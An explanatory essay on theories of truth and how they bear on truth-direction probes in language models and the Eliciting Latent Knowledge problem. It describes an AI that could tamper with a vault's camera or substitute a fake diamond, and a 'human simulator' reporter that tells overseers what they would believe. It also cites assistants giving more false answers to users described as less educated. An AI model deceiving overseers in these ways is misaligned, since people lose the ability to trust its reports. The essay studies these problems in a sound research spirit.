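# Theories of truth and the gap between truth and human opinion in language models

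## Truth directions, latent knowledge and the theories of truth

Large language models produce text by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. They often state falsehoods, and not always because they lack the correct information. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) cites tests in which AI assistants gave more false answers when the prompt described the user as less educated, so better answers were apparently available. Researchers have therefore tried to determine whether statements are true from a model's internal state instead of its output. They look for a truth direction, a line through the model's internal numbers along which true statements separate from false ones.

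To find a truth direction, researchers need example statements that people have already labeled true or false, and those labels reflect what people believe. The direction they find might track truth or only what people would say is true, and the two look alike on ordinary examples.

How serious this problem is depends partly on what truth is. If a statement is true because it fits the facts, whatever anyone thinks, then truth and human opinion are different things and a model could represent either. Some philosophers have tied truth much more closely to opinion. Charles Sanders Peirce identified truth with the opinion that inquiry would finally settle on, and Jürgen Habermas, in his early work, with what people would agree to in a free and equal discussion. Deflationists think truth has no hidden nature, which makes it unclear what a truth direction would represent.

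### Activations and probes

A model breaks a sentence into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers, called an activation, for each token. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, and each activation holds 4,096 numbers (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026, *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*). These numbers can be treated as the coordinates of a point in 4,096-dimensional space. Researchers usually take the activation at the sentence's last token, often the full stop, because information from the whole sentence can collect there. They also have to choose a layer, and the choice affects what they find.

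A probe is a small classifier that someone trains to read a property from these points. A linear probe is about the simplest kind. It has one weight for each number in the activation. Write h for the activation and w for the list of weights. The probe multiplies each number by its weight, adds up the products and adds a constant b:

score = w·h + b

The sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), then maps the score to a number between 0 and 1, which can serve as a probability that the statement is true. A score of 0 becomes 0.5, a score of 2 becomes about 0.88, and a score of −2 becomes about 0.12.

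The points that score exactly 0 form a flat surface that divides the space in two. The truth direction, w, is perpendicular to that surface and points toward the side where the true statements lie. Poulis and colleagues define it the same way, but their formula has no b because they first subtract the average activation μ from every activation. Since w·(h − μ) = w·h − w·μ, this subtraction supplies the constant.

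There is more than one way to fit w. Logistic regression starts from arbitrary weights and computes a probability p for every labelled statement. It charges a penalty of −log p where the label is "true" and −log(1 − p) where the label is "false", then adjusts the weights to bring the total down. Marks and Tegmark favour something cruder. They average the activations of the true statements, average those of the false ones, and take the difference:

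w = μ(true) − μ(false)

Suppose each activation had only two numbers, and the activations averaged (3, 1) for true statements and (1, 2) for false ones. Then w, the difference between these averages, is (2, −1). With equally many statements of each kind, the overall average is (2, 1.5). Subtracting that average from a new statement's activation of (3, 2) gives (1, 0.5). The statement's score is then 2 × 1 − 1 × 0.5 = 1.5, which the sigmoid converts to a probability of about 0.82.

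They prefer the crude method because logistic regression looks for the best dividing surface, which can differ from the direction along which the model stores truth. If some other feature of the sentences overlaps with truth in the activations, logistic regression tilts w to avoid the interference. Describing truth as a single direction is also a simplification, since *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) reports that one direction does not fully capture truth value.

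### Where the labels come from

Both recipes use only activations and labels, so facts about Paris and France enter the calculation only through the label that someone attached to "The city of Paris is in France". If the labels instead marked which statements appear in school textbooks, the same arithmetic would return a direction for appearing in textbooks, provided the model had one. Poulis and colleagues acknowledge this and define truth, for their experiments, as agreement with the "gold label", the answer recorded in the dataset.

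Marks and Tegmark used several sources to label their datasets. For sentences about cities, they took large cities from Geonames, a database of place names, and wrote one true and one false sentence for each. For sentences about Spanish vocabulary, they started with a list of translations, and Marks, who speaks Spanish, deleted the ambiguous ones by hand. For sentences comparing two numbers, they needed only arithmetic. They also borrowed a set of miscellaneous claims that an older model had generated and people had rated, and kept only those on which the raters all agreed, so the label "true" in that set records the raters' unanimous agreement.

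Even the simplest material involves someone's judgement. One of the sample sentences, labelled "true", places Sevastopol in Ukraine. Most governments would agree, but Russia, which annexed the city in 2014, would not.

Marks and Tegmark chose simple, uncontroversial statements to be sure that the models could tell which were true. They accept that, as a result, their data cannot separate true statements from those that are widely believed or believed by educated people. Let T(s) be 1 when statement s is true and 0 when it is false, and let C(s) be 1 when people accept s and 0 when they reject it. If T(s) = C(s) for every statement in the training set, the two sets of labels are identical, so any fitting method returns the same w for both.

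Only statements on which T and C differ can show which of the two a probe reads. Marks and Tegmark used the same approach to separate truth from a different rival, the likelihood of the text. A model that has read "The city of Paris is not in" rates "France" as the most probable country to come next, and the resulting sentence is false. Across their negated city sentences, truth and probability correlate at −0.63, so a probe that read only probability could be told apart from one that read truth. Surface wording is also a poor candidate for what a probe reads, because *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) found that wording alone predicts the labels at close to chance on most truth datasets.

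Truth is harder to separate from opinion. A researcher would need false statements that people generally believe, and whoever labels them false will rely on better evidence than the public has, on specialists, or on hindsight. Most geologists rejected continental drift in 1930, so a dataset from that year would have labelled it false. Today's label is better, but it is also the opinion of today's geologists, so a sceptic can say that a probe agreeing with it tracks informed opinion instead of popular opinion.

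### The SmartVault

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) raise the same difficulty for a system that understands more than the people training it. They wrote the report for the Alignment Research Center, which studies how to make powerful AI systems do what their makers intend, and built it around a thought experiment.

The SmartVault is a building full of sensors and machinery that protects a diamond. Its owners can watch the room through a camera but cannot operate the machinery, so an AI does. The core of the AI is a predictor that takes the video so far and a possible sequence of actions, and outputs what the camera will show next. The AI searches through many action sequences for one whose predicted video people would judge to be good, then carries out those actions.

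Some action sequences lead to a video that looks fine even though the diamond is gone, for example because a fake was put on the pedestal or the camera was tampered with. To predict the video correctly in these cases, the predictor must somehow take account of the fake or the tampering, so the information the owners want is somewhere in its computation. Extracting that information is the problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). Christiano and colleagues give their own criteria for when the word "knows" applies.

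The first thing to try is adding a reporter, a second output attached to the predictor's internal computation that answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" Training the reporter requires correct answers, so its trainers use only easy cases, in which a weak AI runs the vault and people can follow everything that happens. They hope the reporter will still answer honestly in cases that nobody can follow.

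This training could produce two very different reporters. To describe them, Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor and the human each reason with a Bayes net, a network of variables with arrows showing which depend on which. The two nets have different variables. The predictor's net might have a variable for what is at each position (x, y, z) in space, while the human's has a single variable for where the diamond is, with values such as "inside the SmartVault" and "inside a robber's pack".

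The direct translator finds the diamond in the predictor's positions and sets the human's variable to match. The human simulator ignores most of the predictor's computation and uses only the actions and the predicted video to compute what a person would conclude from them. The report describes the translator's output as what the human should believe and the simulator's output as what the human would believe.

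| Case | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? | In the training data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond safe, and people can see why | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Clumsy theft that anyone would notice | No | No | Yes |
| Swap for a fake that no person could detect | No | Yes | No |

The two reporters give identical answers on the training data, so they have the same loss (the number that training reduces), and nothing in the data favours the translator. Any mistakes in the human labels favour the simulator, because training rewards it for copying them and penalizes the translator for answering correctly.

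Christiano and colleagues consider several ways to get better labellers, but in each case a new bad reporter fits the new labels by simulating the better-informed labeller. One way is to have the person who planned the tampering label the case, since they know about it. Another is to use AI assistants to help people do science faster and understand more of what the vault's AI understands. The new reporter fails only when the vault's AI exploits something that even the improved human understanding leaves out.

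This sequence of simulators connects ELK to the philosophy of truth, because it moves from what an ordinary viewer would think toward what people would think if they were much better placed to judge. But the counterexamples rely on a limit on computation. Christiano and colleagues want a method that needs only a little more computation than training the vault's AI without any safeguard. Human understanding may fall short within that limit, whereas Peirce's theory is about inquiry without one.

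### Four accounts of truth

According to the correspondence theory, a statement is true when it matches how things are, regardless of what anyone thinks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Correspondence Theory of Truth* includes Bertrand Russell's 1912 version, in which a belief is true when a fact corresponds to it and false when none does. "The diamond is in the vault" can therefore be false even if every camera and guard indicates that the diamond is there.

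Peirce, an American logician and scientist, defined truth in 1878 as the opinion that everyone who investigates is "fated" to agree on in the end. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Pragmatic Theory of Truth* (2019), he later preferred a conditional wording, in which a true belief is one that people would reach if they took inquiry as far as it could go, whether or not they ever do.

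The consensus theory comes from the early work of the German philosopher and social theorist Jürgen Habermas. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas (1929—2026)* explains, he started from the observation that someone who states a fact claims that it is true and is obliged to give grounds for it. On this theory, a statement is true if everyone would agree to it in an ideal speech situation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas* lists his later version of the conditions for such a situation: the discussion excludes nobody with something relevant to contribute, all have an equal voice, all are free to speak honestly without deceiving others or themselves, and nothing in the procedure coerces them.

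Deflationists believe that truth has no underlying nature for any of these theories to find. On their view, to call "snow is white" true is to say that snow is white, and the T-schema, "'p' is true if and only if p", covers everything significant about truth. The word "true" is still useful because it lets speakers generalize, as in "everything Smith says is true", when they could not list all of Smith's statements. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deflationism About Truth* (1997) presents this as the main reason for having the concept.

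Peirce and Habermas equated truth with an idealized consensus, the one people would reach under better conditions, and not with actual consensus, which is what people, or a group such as current experts, accept now. Someone can accept the T-schema without being a deflationist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truth* (2006) explains that the logician Alfred Tarski required every adequate theory of truth to imply the schema's instances. Deflationists differ from their opponents in holding that these instances are a complete account of truth.

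Philosophers are divided over theories of truth. In a 2009 survey of faculty at 99 leading departments, 50.8 per cent accepted or leaned toward correspondence, 24.8 per cent deflationism and 6.9 per cent epistemic theories, while 17.5 per cent gave some other answer. Epistemic theories, which include those of Peirce and the early Habermas, define truth by what people could come to know or justify.

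### Meaning, making true and finding out

Much confusion about truth comes from treating separate questions as one. The philosopher Richard Kirkham distinguished what it is for a statement to be true, how one can judge whether it probably is, and what people are doing when they call it true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses his scheme to sort the pragmatic theories. A slightly different division is useful for language models: what "true" means, what makes a statement true, and how anyone finds out whether it is.

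The T-schema may well be enough to capture the meaning of the word "true", in the sense of what a competent speaker grasps. Most correspondence theorists would not object, since few of them think "true" is a synonym for "corresponds with a fact". They are explaining the property of being true, much as a chemist can say what gold consists of without claiming to report what jewellers mean by "gold".

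The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates two readings of the question "What makes a statement true?" The first asks what makes a particular statement true, such as "the diamond is in the vault", and a natural answer is the diamond's being in the vault. A follower of Peirce can accept that answer and add that the diamond's being there is why a long enough investigation would end in the opinion that it is there, so pointing at the diamond does not refute Peirce. The second reading asks what the statement's being true consists in. Here the theories conflict, because truth consists in fitting the fact on the correspondence theory and in being where inquiry would end up on Peirce's.

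People test whether a statement is true by observing, measuring, asking specialists and comparing findings. Expert agreement is good evidence of truth on any of the four theories. A probe is also a test. One that sorted every statement correctly would be an excellent test for truth, but its success would not show that truth is a direction in a model's activations, just as a thermometer's use of the length of a column of liquid to show temperature does not show that temperature is a length.

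Agreement among well-placed people can be a test of truth without being its definition. Confusing the two leads to two mistakes. The first is to conclude that truth is whatever well-placed people accept, because researchers can check their labels only against what those people accept. The second is to conclude that labels based on agreement are worthless, because truth is something more than agreement. By the same reasoning, most of what people learn from textbooks would be worthless.

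The distinction also affects how strong a claim Peirce's theory makes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes pragmatic theories as mainly about how people judge truth and what they do when they call something true. On that reading, Peirce's theory hardly competes with the correspondence theory. The stronger version, which is the one that matters for language models, is that being true is nothing more than being the opinion that inquiry would settle on. If that is right, the gap between truth and human opinion is a gap between present human opinion and an ideal form of it.

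### Two questions

A truth direction might track idealized consensus rather than what people accept now. Because nobody can label statements with the results of an inquiry that hasn't been carried out, researchers would have to find such a direction using labels that record actual opinion, or without labels. They would then have to distinguish it from a direction that tracks actual opinion.

ELK may not need the correspondence theory of truth, although Christiano and colleagues write of "objective properties of the outside world", and a diamond that is missing while everyone believes it is there looks like a textbook case for that theory. To distinguish the translator from the simulator, it might be enough that what people would believe after watching the video differs from what they would believe after investigating the vault for as long as it took.

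## Peirce: truth as what inquiry would settle on

Charles Sanders Peirce arrived at his account of truth by asking why people investigate anything. In his 1878 magazine article *How to Make Our Ideas Clear*, he uses "doubt" for any open question, however small. For example, a passenger choosing whether to pay a streetcar fare with a nickel or five coppers is in doubt while he hesitates and has a belief once he decides. Inquiry is whatever leads from doubt to belief, and it can take a fraction of a second or many years.

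On Peirce's account, a belief is a habit of action. Someone who believes that the ice on a pond is thin walks round the pond today and would do the same tomorrow. If two people would act alike in every possible circumstance, they hold the same belief, whatever words they use for it.

Peirce's *The Fixation of Belief*, an article from two months earlier, compares four ways to get rid of a doubt. A person can cling to an opinion and avoid anything that might upset it, accept whatever an institution lays down, or adopt whatever seems agreeable to reason. These three methods tend to fail when people meet others who have settled on something different. The fourth is science, in a broad sense, where the answer depends on something that human thinking cannot affect. Peirce's theory of truth concerns the opinions that this method would produce.

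### The pragmatic maxim

Peirce distinguished three levels at which a person can grasp an idea. *Charles Peirce's Limit Concept of Truth* (Legg, 2014) illustrates them with hardness. At the lowest level, someone can recognise a hard table. At the next, they can define hardness as the ability to resist pressure. At the highest, they know what to expect from a hard table, for example that their lunch will not fall through it.

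The pragmatic maxim is Peirce's rule for reaching the highest level of clarity. One lists all the effects one expects a thing to have that could conceivably matter in practice, and the idea of those effects is one's whole idea of the thing. For example, calling a body heavy means only that it will fall if nothing holds it up.

Peirce then applied the maxim to reality. He already had a dictionary definition of the real as whatever has its character independently of what anybody thinks that character is. But he wanted to know what difference it makes to call something real. He answered that real things affect people by causing beliefs. Since people can also believe fictions, he needed a way to tell true beliefs from false ones.

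Peirce based his account of truth on the way scientists come to agree. An astronomer might calculate the speed of light from the eclipses of Jupiter's moons, while a physicist measures it in a laboratory. Their first results may differ, but they converge as each improves the method. The investigators do not choose the conclusion they reach; Peirce wrote that "a force outside of themselves" carries them to it. He therefore identified truth with "the opinion which is fated to be ultimately agreed to by all who investigate". He explained in a footnote that "fated" only means sure to happen, as in "We are all fated to die."

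### From "will" to "would"

Taken literally, the 1878 sentence makes truth depend on what people go on to do. Suppose an asteroid destroys humanity next year, before anyone has counted the moons of some distant planet. If truth is the opinion investigators will reach, there is no truth about how many moons the planet has, because nobody will ever reach an opinion about it.

Peirce partly saw this at the time. He allowed that human perversity might lead everyone to accept an arbitrary proposition for as long as the species lasted. He wrote that the proposition would still be false, and that a later species able and inclined to investigate would come to the true opinion. His later wordings are explicitly conditional. In one from 1901, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, truth is agreement with the "ideal limit" towards which endless investigation would tend to bring scientific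 belief.

The conditional wording works only if there are facts about what would have happened, and in 1878 Peirce was inclined to deny that there are. He imagined a diamond that forms inside a cushion of soft cotton and stays there until it burns up, so its hardness is never tested. He thought people could call it soft without saying anything false, because the question was only about how to arrange their language. By the same reasoning, what an inquiry that nobody carried out would have found is also a question about language. Peirce changed his mind in 1905 and held that the diamond really was hard, because it would have resisted scratching.

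The word "limit" comes from mathematics. Someone calculating π gets 3.14, then 3.14159, and can continue forever as the error shrinks towards zero. π has no last digit, but it is still a definite number. Legg argues that Peirce likewise meant the "end" of inquiry as an aim, not as a prediction that science will one day finish. Bertrand Russell missed this when he objected that the last man on earth would be too busy keeping warm to have wise opinions.

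Nor does Peirce need a time at which people know everything. He needs only the weaker of these two claims:

- For every question, there is some time by which inquiry would have settled it.
- There is some time by which inquiry would have settled every question.

The philosopher Mark Johnston argued that Peirce's final theory could not contain all truths, because Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent theory rich enough for arithmetic leaves some arithmetical truths unprovable. Legg replies that Peirce never needed a single final theory from which all the answers follow. Each question could eventually be settled without there ever being a time when all of them are, just as every guest in a hotel eventually leaves but the hotel may never be empty.

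W. V. Quine objected to the limit for a different reason. One number can be nearer to π than another, but he saw no such measure for theories. Legg answers that scientists compare theories all the time, and that one theory is nearer the truth than another if it differs only by an extra hypothesis that correctly predicts something the other misses. This is plausible when one theory extends another, but it helps less when two theories describe the world in quite different terms and each predicts things the other does not.

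### Experience that resists opinion

For Peirce, agreement alone does not make an opinion true. In a passage that Legg quotes, Peirce imagines persuading himself and everyone else who has seen the inkstand on his table that it is an optical illusion. Sooner or later, he thinks, a camera, a balance or new witnesses would force people to recognise that it is there. If a drug in the water supply made everyone believe for ever that the earth was flat, their agreement would be permanent, but it would not be the result of inquiry.

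The British philosopher David Wiggins made this an explicit condition. Misak (2026), in *Reclaiming Pluralism from the Truth Pluralist*, endorses his view that people's convergence on a belief bears on truth only if the best explanation of it is that the belief is true. Her example is the belief that the Covid virus was rare in Lethbridge, Alberta, on a particular day in July 2020. Her belief was aimed at truth if she held it because the virus was in fact rare there, but it was closer to wishful thinking if she held it because she wanted to visit her parents.

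This condition brings Peirce close to the correspondence theory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he considered that theory nominally correct but useless, because it does not explain what true beliefs are good for or how to find them. Frank Ramsey, the Cambridge philosopher who took up Peirce's ideas in the 1920s, held much the same view. He accepted that a belief is true if things are as the believer takes them to be, but thought the word "correspondence" explained nothing further.

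The condition also makes it hard to define truth by agreement, because Wiggins has to mention the fact agreed on to say which kind of agreement counts. Anyone who used his condition to define the truth of "the virus was rare" would already be relying on the virus being rare.

### A definition or a clarification?

Misak has defended Peirce since her book *Truth and the End of Inquiry* (1991), but she replaces fated agreement with indefeasibility. For her, a true belief is one that no experience or argument would overturn, however much further people investigated and debated. Crispin Wright's notion of superassertibility is closely related. A statement is superassertible if it is warranted at some stage of inquiry and remains so however inquiry is extended.

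Her account links truth and inquiry in both directions:

1. If a belief is true, it would stand up to inquiry, however far inquiry went.
2. If a belief would stand up to inquiry, however far inquiry went, it is true.

Someone who defines truth this way accepts both statements and adds that being true is nothing more than standing up in this way. Misak does not add that, and instead offers what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a "pragmatic elucidation", an account of what people commit themselves to when they assert something. Someone who asserts that a bridge is safe, for example, commits to expecting that further tests will not show otherwise, giving reasons, and withdrawing the claim if the tests go badly. *Peirce on Inquiry and Truth* (2001), a doctoral dissertation, also denies that Peirce was defining truth and treats the end of inquiry as an assumption that guides science.

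Peirce's own words leave the matter open. The maxim is a tool for making ideas clear, which supports Misak's reading. But in the 1878 article Peirce also writes that the reality of what is real "does depend on the real fact that investigation is destined to lead" to a belief in it. This is a claim about reality, which goes well beyond a claim about what speakers commit themselves to.

Critics of the pragmatists have long argued that identifying signs of truth cannot replace explaining what truth is, since nobody can choose the right signs without knowing what they are signs of. The philosopher Susan Haack replies that pragmatists would reject this distinction. If the meaning of a word lies in its use, then explaining how people apply "true" may be all a theory can do.

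Misak also argues that if a belief would survive every possible test, asking whether it is "really" true adds nothing, because no answer could make a difference to inquiry. *Pragmatic Scruples and the Correspondence Theory of Truth* (2010) describes this argument, though it defends the correspondence theory. A correspondence theorist can reply that a question may have an answer even if the answer makes no difference to anybody. Whether that reply works depends on the pragmatic maxim, which rules out differences in meaning that could never show up in practice. Someone who rejects the maxim has little reason to accept Misak's argument.

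### James and Dewey

William James, Peirce's friend, who made pragmatism famous, tied truth much more closely than Peirce did to what people have already found useful or confirmed. He called the true "the expedient in the way of our thinking" and wrote that an idea becomes true as events verify it. John Dewey, another classical pragmatist, came to prefer the phrase "warranted assertibility" and held that a claim is neither true nor false until someone has tested it.

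On Peirce's view, the claim that a sealed jar holds an even number of coins is true or false even before anyone counts them, because a count would show the number to be even or odd. Dewey holds that the claim is neither true nor false until someone counts, and much of what James wrote has the same consequence.

Peirce objected that if truth is a kind of satisfaction, it must be the satisfaction people would find if they carried inquiry to its end, not any they actually have. Ramsey made a related point about the belief in hell. Someone who holds it avoids whatever would lead to hell, which is useful if hell exists. If hell does not exist, the belief only deprives them of some enjoyment. Whether the belief is useful depends on whether it is true, so a pragmatist still has to ask whether there is a hell.

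### Buried secrets

Peirce himself raised the best-known objection to his view, which concerns facts that have left no trace. He asked whether forgotten details of history and the lost books of the ancients fail to be real because nobody can ever know them.

J. J. C. Smart's example is the claim that Winston Churchill sneezed exactly two more times than Franklin Roosevelt on a certain date in 1941. Suppose that nobody counted and no physical trace remains. Inquiry would then never settle on either the claim or its denial, so if truth is what inquiry would settle on, neither is true. But each man sneezed a definite number of times that day, possibly zero, so either the claim or its denial must be true.

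Peirce's first reply was that nobody can know in advance what inquiry will be unable to find. Legg recounts that the French philosopher Auguste Comte gave the chemical composition of the stars as an example of something science could never discover. Soon afterwards, astronomers used the spectroscope, an instrument that splits light into its colours, to find out what stars contain. Peirce asked who could guess the result of ten thousand more years of science, or a million.

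Comte's mistake is a good reason to distrust confident predictions about what science cannot do, but it is weaker evidence that every fact can be discovered. Starlight already carried the information astronomers needed, and they only lacked an instrument to read it. A sneeze may leave no comparable trace. The critic also does not have to identify a fact that is beyond recovery, because the definition fails if even one exists. Peirce agreed that what people don't know vastly exceeds what they do.

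His later reply was more modest. Legg reports Christopher Hookway's argument that Peirce stopped treating the true opinion as fated and came to treat it as a regulative hope, an assumption that guides what people do. A detective who takes on a case has to hope that she can solve it, or she would have no reason to look, but she doesn't have to believe that every case can be solved. In a letter of 1908 Peirce wrote that he did not claim there must be a belief that a person would reach by inquiring far enough, and added, "I only say that that alone is what I call Truth."

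This is a sensible account of why people inquire, but the last sentence of the letter leaves the objection in place. If the hope fails for Churchill's sneezes, Peirce has nothing to call the truth about them. A follower could accept that some claims are neither true nor false. Misak, for instance, allows that there may be no truth about which of several good charities she should give to. But this is much harder to accept about how often a man sneezed.

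The pragmatic maxim does not help here either. Legg uses it against Johnston, who imagined things that are undetectable by nature. Nobody can expect any effects from such things, so by the maxim talk of them is meaningless. But a sneeze has plenty of effects, including a sound that anyone in the room could have heard.

Misak's reading handles this problem better because it allows for truths that nobody will ever be in a position to assert. Anyone who asserted the claim about the sneezes would be committed to producing evidence they could not get, but the claim could still be true. However, this answer gives up the idea that truth is what inquiry would settle on. Buried secrets therefore count heavily against Peirce's theory as a definition of truth and much less against it as a clarification. The knowability paradox, a logical argument against the claim that every truth could be known, is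 a further difficulty for the definition.

### Where the line moves

Even if Peirce was defining truth, he left a great deal of room for people to be wrong.

| Opinion | Could it be wrong on the correspondence theory? | Could it be wrong if Peirce's account defines truth? |
|---|---|---|
| What most people believe now | Yes | Yes |
| What today's experts believe | Yes | Yes |
| What everyone believes for as long as humanity lasts | Yes | Yes |
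| What inquiry would settle on, however far it went | Yes | No |

The two theories differ only in the last row. Peirce wrote that reality is independent of what "you or I or any finite number of men" may think about it. No actual group, however large or expert, can guarantee that its opinion is true.

Thieves might replace the diamond in the SmartVault with a fake that fools every guard for a thousand years. The belief that the diamond is there would still be false on Peirce's theory, because a proper test of the stone would expose the fake. Peirce would deny only that a theft could stay hidden from every possible investigation, however long, though a correspondence theorist can accept that possibility.

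The labels on a dataset belong in the upper rows of the table, since they record what some people accepted at some date. A researcher who follows Peirce therefore has as much reason to worry about wrong labels as one who accepts the correspondence theory. Neither has to conclude that most labels are wrong. Legg notes that, on Peirce's view, people get around the world with few nasty surprises, so many of their beliefs are probably true already, although they can't be certain which ones.

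### Language models as inquirers

For Peirce, an opinion counts towards truth only if the world can correct it, so it matters whether the world can correct a language model. Legg's *Peirce and Generative AI* approaches this question through Peirce's theory of signs. An icon stands for something by sharing its structure, as a map does. An index has a direct connection to its object, like a finger pointing at a place. A symbol works by convention, as the word "city" does.

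Inquiry needs all of them. Legg imagines finding a bright pink beetle and naming it. The name begins as an index, because she attaches it to the insect in front of her. She then describes what the beetle looks like and when it mates. Other people find more specimens, some of which don't fit her description, so they revise it. In time the name becomes a general symbol backed by tested knowledge.

A model that learns only from text learns in great detail which words occur near which others, but nothing in its training ties it to particular objects that could prove it wrong. Legg quotes OpenAI's explanation that ChatGPT made things up because there was "no source of truth" during part of its training.

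She also thinks that these models lack the structure that makes logic binding. A person who understands a statement sees that it excludes its denial, whereas the model has only learned that the two rarely occur together. She cites a reported case in which ChatGPT stated that Romeo kills himself at the end of the play and then that there was no way to know whether he dies. She also cites a test of propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or" and "not", on which ChatGPT scored 48 per cent and GPT-4 64 per cent. This part of her case is outdated, because current models reason far better and can write long proofs that pass a formal proof checker.

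Legg concludes that language models "as currently implemented" are not inquirers in their own right. She holds that grasping truth requires several thinkers who interact with one another and with a shared environment, in which they keep acting and getting feedback.

Even a model trained only on text has some indirect contact with objects. People wrote that Paris is in France because it is, and the model produces the sentence because people wrote it. So the fact helps explain the model's output, much as Wiggins's condition requires, but only through what people wrote. If all the writers were mistaken, the model will probably repeat the mistake, though it might do better if they also recorded measurements that conflict with their conclusions.

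Models that act have a more direct link to the world. *Peirce and Generative AI* (Richmond, 2025), a post to a Peirce mailing list, relays an exchange between Legg and a reader who raised coding agents, models whose code runs and changes things in the world. Legg called the point "somewhat true", but said that genuine contact with the world is a continuous loop. If a yellow chair in front of her turned into a yellow snake, she would react and try to update her beliefs at once. She called code that someone tests only later "not entirely dynamic".

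Peirce's account requires that a result be able to overturn an opinion, but it does not seem to require that the result come quickly. Astronomers, whom he took as his model of inquiry, may wait years for an observation. A coding agent that runs a program, reads the error message and rewrites the code meets the requirement within the task, since the program fails whatever anybody thinks of it. But unless the agent keeps notes or its developers train it on the result, it may start the next task with the same mistaken expectation.

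Tests can also reintroduce human opinion. If a programmer writes a test that expects the wrong answer, the agent must give that answer to pass. A laboratory instrument has less of this problem, because nobody decides in advance what it will read. But sensors can correct a model only about what they register. If thieves put a photograph of the diamond in front of the vault's camera, a model that relies on the camera will stay wrong until it or somebody else checks the diamond another way.

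## Habermas and Rorty: truth as agreement among speakers

Jürgen Habermas started from a conversation between two people, rather than from an investigator in doubt as Peirce had. He asked what a speaker commits to by telling someone that something is the case, and developed his answer into a theory of truth in the 1973 essay "Wahrheitstheorien" ("Theories of Truth"). He later abandoned the theory, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy he never allowed the essay to appear in English.

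### What a speaker claims

Suppose a woman tells her neighbour, "The water in the Mill Lane well is unsafe to drink." She claims that her statement is true, that she means it, and that it is appropriate for her to say it to him. Habermas calls these validity claims. He first listed four and later kept these three, as Ueda (2020) explains in *Kantian Pragmatism and the Habermasian Anti-Deflationist Account of Truth*.

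Usually the hearer accepts all three and acts on them, in this case by fetching his water elsewhere. If he doubts that the statement is true, they can move to what Habermas calls discourse, setting aside the practical business and exchanging only reasons. People can settle disputes about truth and rightness this way, but not disputes about sincerity. If the neighbour suspects the woman of lying, he will learn more by watching what she drinks than by listening to her arguments.

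In Habermas's 1973 theory, a statement is true if everyone would agree with it in such a discussion. Cormick (2020), in *Habermas, Rorty, and the Problem of Competent Interlocutors*, quotes the central sentence: "The condition of the truth of statements is the potential agreement of all others." The "others" include everyone Habermas could have talked to if his life had spanned human history.

Habermas preferred the consensus theory of truth to the correspondence theory because he thought "reality" could only mean whatever true statements state. If so, explaining truth by appealing to reality is circular. A correspondence theorist can reply that arsenic was in the ground long before anyone made statements about it, so we can pick out reality without relying on true statements.

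### The ideal speech situation

People can agree because they are frightened, because someone has misled them, or because the person who knows better was not in the room. Habermas therefore counted only a rational consensus, and he tried to say what makes a consensus rational by describing the discussion that leads to it. In an ideal speech situation, everyone has the same chance:

- to start a discussion and keep it going by speaking, asking and answering
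- to put forward assertions, interpretations, explanations and justifications, and to challenge other people's
- to express their own attitudes and feelings
- to give orders and resist them, to allow and forbid, and to call others to account.

The last two chances concern how people deal with one another outside the discussion. For example, a worker who cannot refuse his employer's orders is unlikely to contradict him in the discussion.

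The participants must also be free to question the concepts someone first used to make the claim. Habermas thought that when all these conditions hold, only the "unforced force of the better argument" moves people, and any consensus they reach is rational. The Habermas Machine, an AI system that drafts statements for groups to endorse, takes its name from his work.

Habermas did not think that real discussions meet these conditions. He claimed that people who argue seriously have to assume something like them, because otherwise they could see any agreement only as the result of pressure. He later came to dislike the phrase "ideal speech situation", which suggests a state that real discussions ought to approach. The four conditions given earlier come from his later account of what people assume when they argue.

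### A dispute about a well

The Mill Lane well stands next to a metalworks. At a village meeting, the woman supports her claim with a laboratory report showing 40 micrograms of arsenic per litre, four times the World Health Organization's guideline of 10. The metalworks manager objects that the sample bottle was dirty. The villagers take a second sample in a clean bottle, and the laboratory finds 38.

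The manager now says that the guideline is too cautious and that water is "unsafe" only if it has made somebody ill. This challenges a concept, so the participants have to discuss what "unsafe" should mean. A doctor points out that arsenic can take years to cause disease. Under the manager's definition, people could call the water unsafe only after it had harmed someone, which would make the word useless as a warning.

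Two of the manager's employees have seen waste being tipped near the well, but they say nothing because he could dismiss them. The villagers, many of whom also depend on the works, vote that the water is safe.

On Habermas's theory, the truth about the water is what everyone would agree on if the employees could speak without fear, anyone else with something to contribute could join in, and the discussion went on until nobody had an unanswered objection. Even a unanimous vote would not make the water safe. If the discussion would end in agreement that the water is unsafe, then it is true that it is unsafe, and the villagers are wrong.

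In this procedure, measurements count as reasons that somebody offers. This understates their importance, since the second sample did more to answer the manager than any speech could have. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly notes that Habermas tends to separate action sharply from discourse, and suggests that critical testing, as in the sciences, combines the two.

### Rational and still false

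If the village were in 1700, no one could detect the small traces of arsenic in its well. The villagers might discuss the well as equals, with nothing to gain from the outcome, and all agree that it is safe because the water is clear, it tastes good, and people who drink it seem no less healthy than people who don't. They would be wrong, even though they had met every condition on the list.

The German philosopher Albrecht Wellmer made this objection using the example of Newton's physics. Nineteenth-century physicists agreed on it for excellent reasons, but later physicists found that it is not exactly true. A defender of the 1973 theory has to deny that the earlier consensus was rational, which is hard to believe given how carefully those physicists argued and how much evidence they had. An interviewer for the *New Left Review* similarly asked Habermas whether an ideally rational discussion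 among ancient Greeks would have reached the truth about physics.

Habermas could answer that ideal conditions include enough time and evidence, which neither the villagers nor the physicists had. But this answer brings his view close to Peirce's limit of inquiry. People can try to make a meeting fairer, but they cannot hold anything like a discussion that takes in all future evidence.

Habermas came to accept that defining truth as what speakers would agree on under ideal conditions leads to a dilemma. A consensus reached under conditions that people can roughly meet may be false. But if the conditions are strong enough to guarantee truth, people can't come close to meeting them and so can't use them as a guide.

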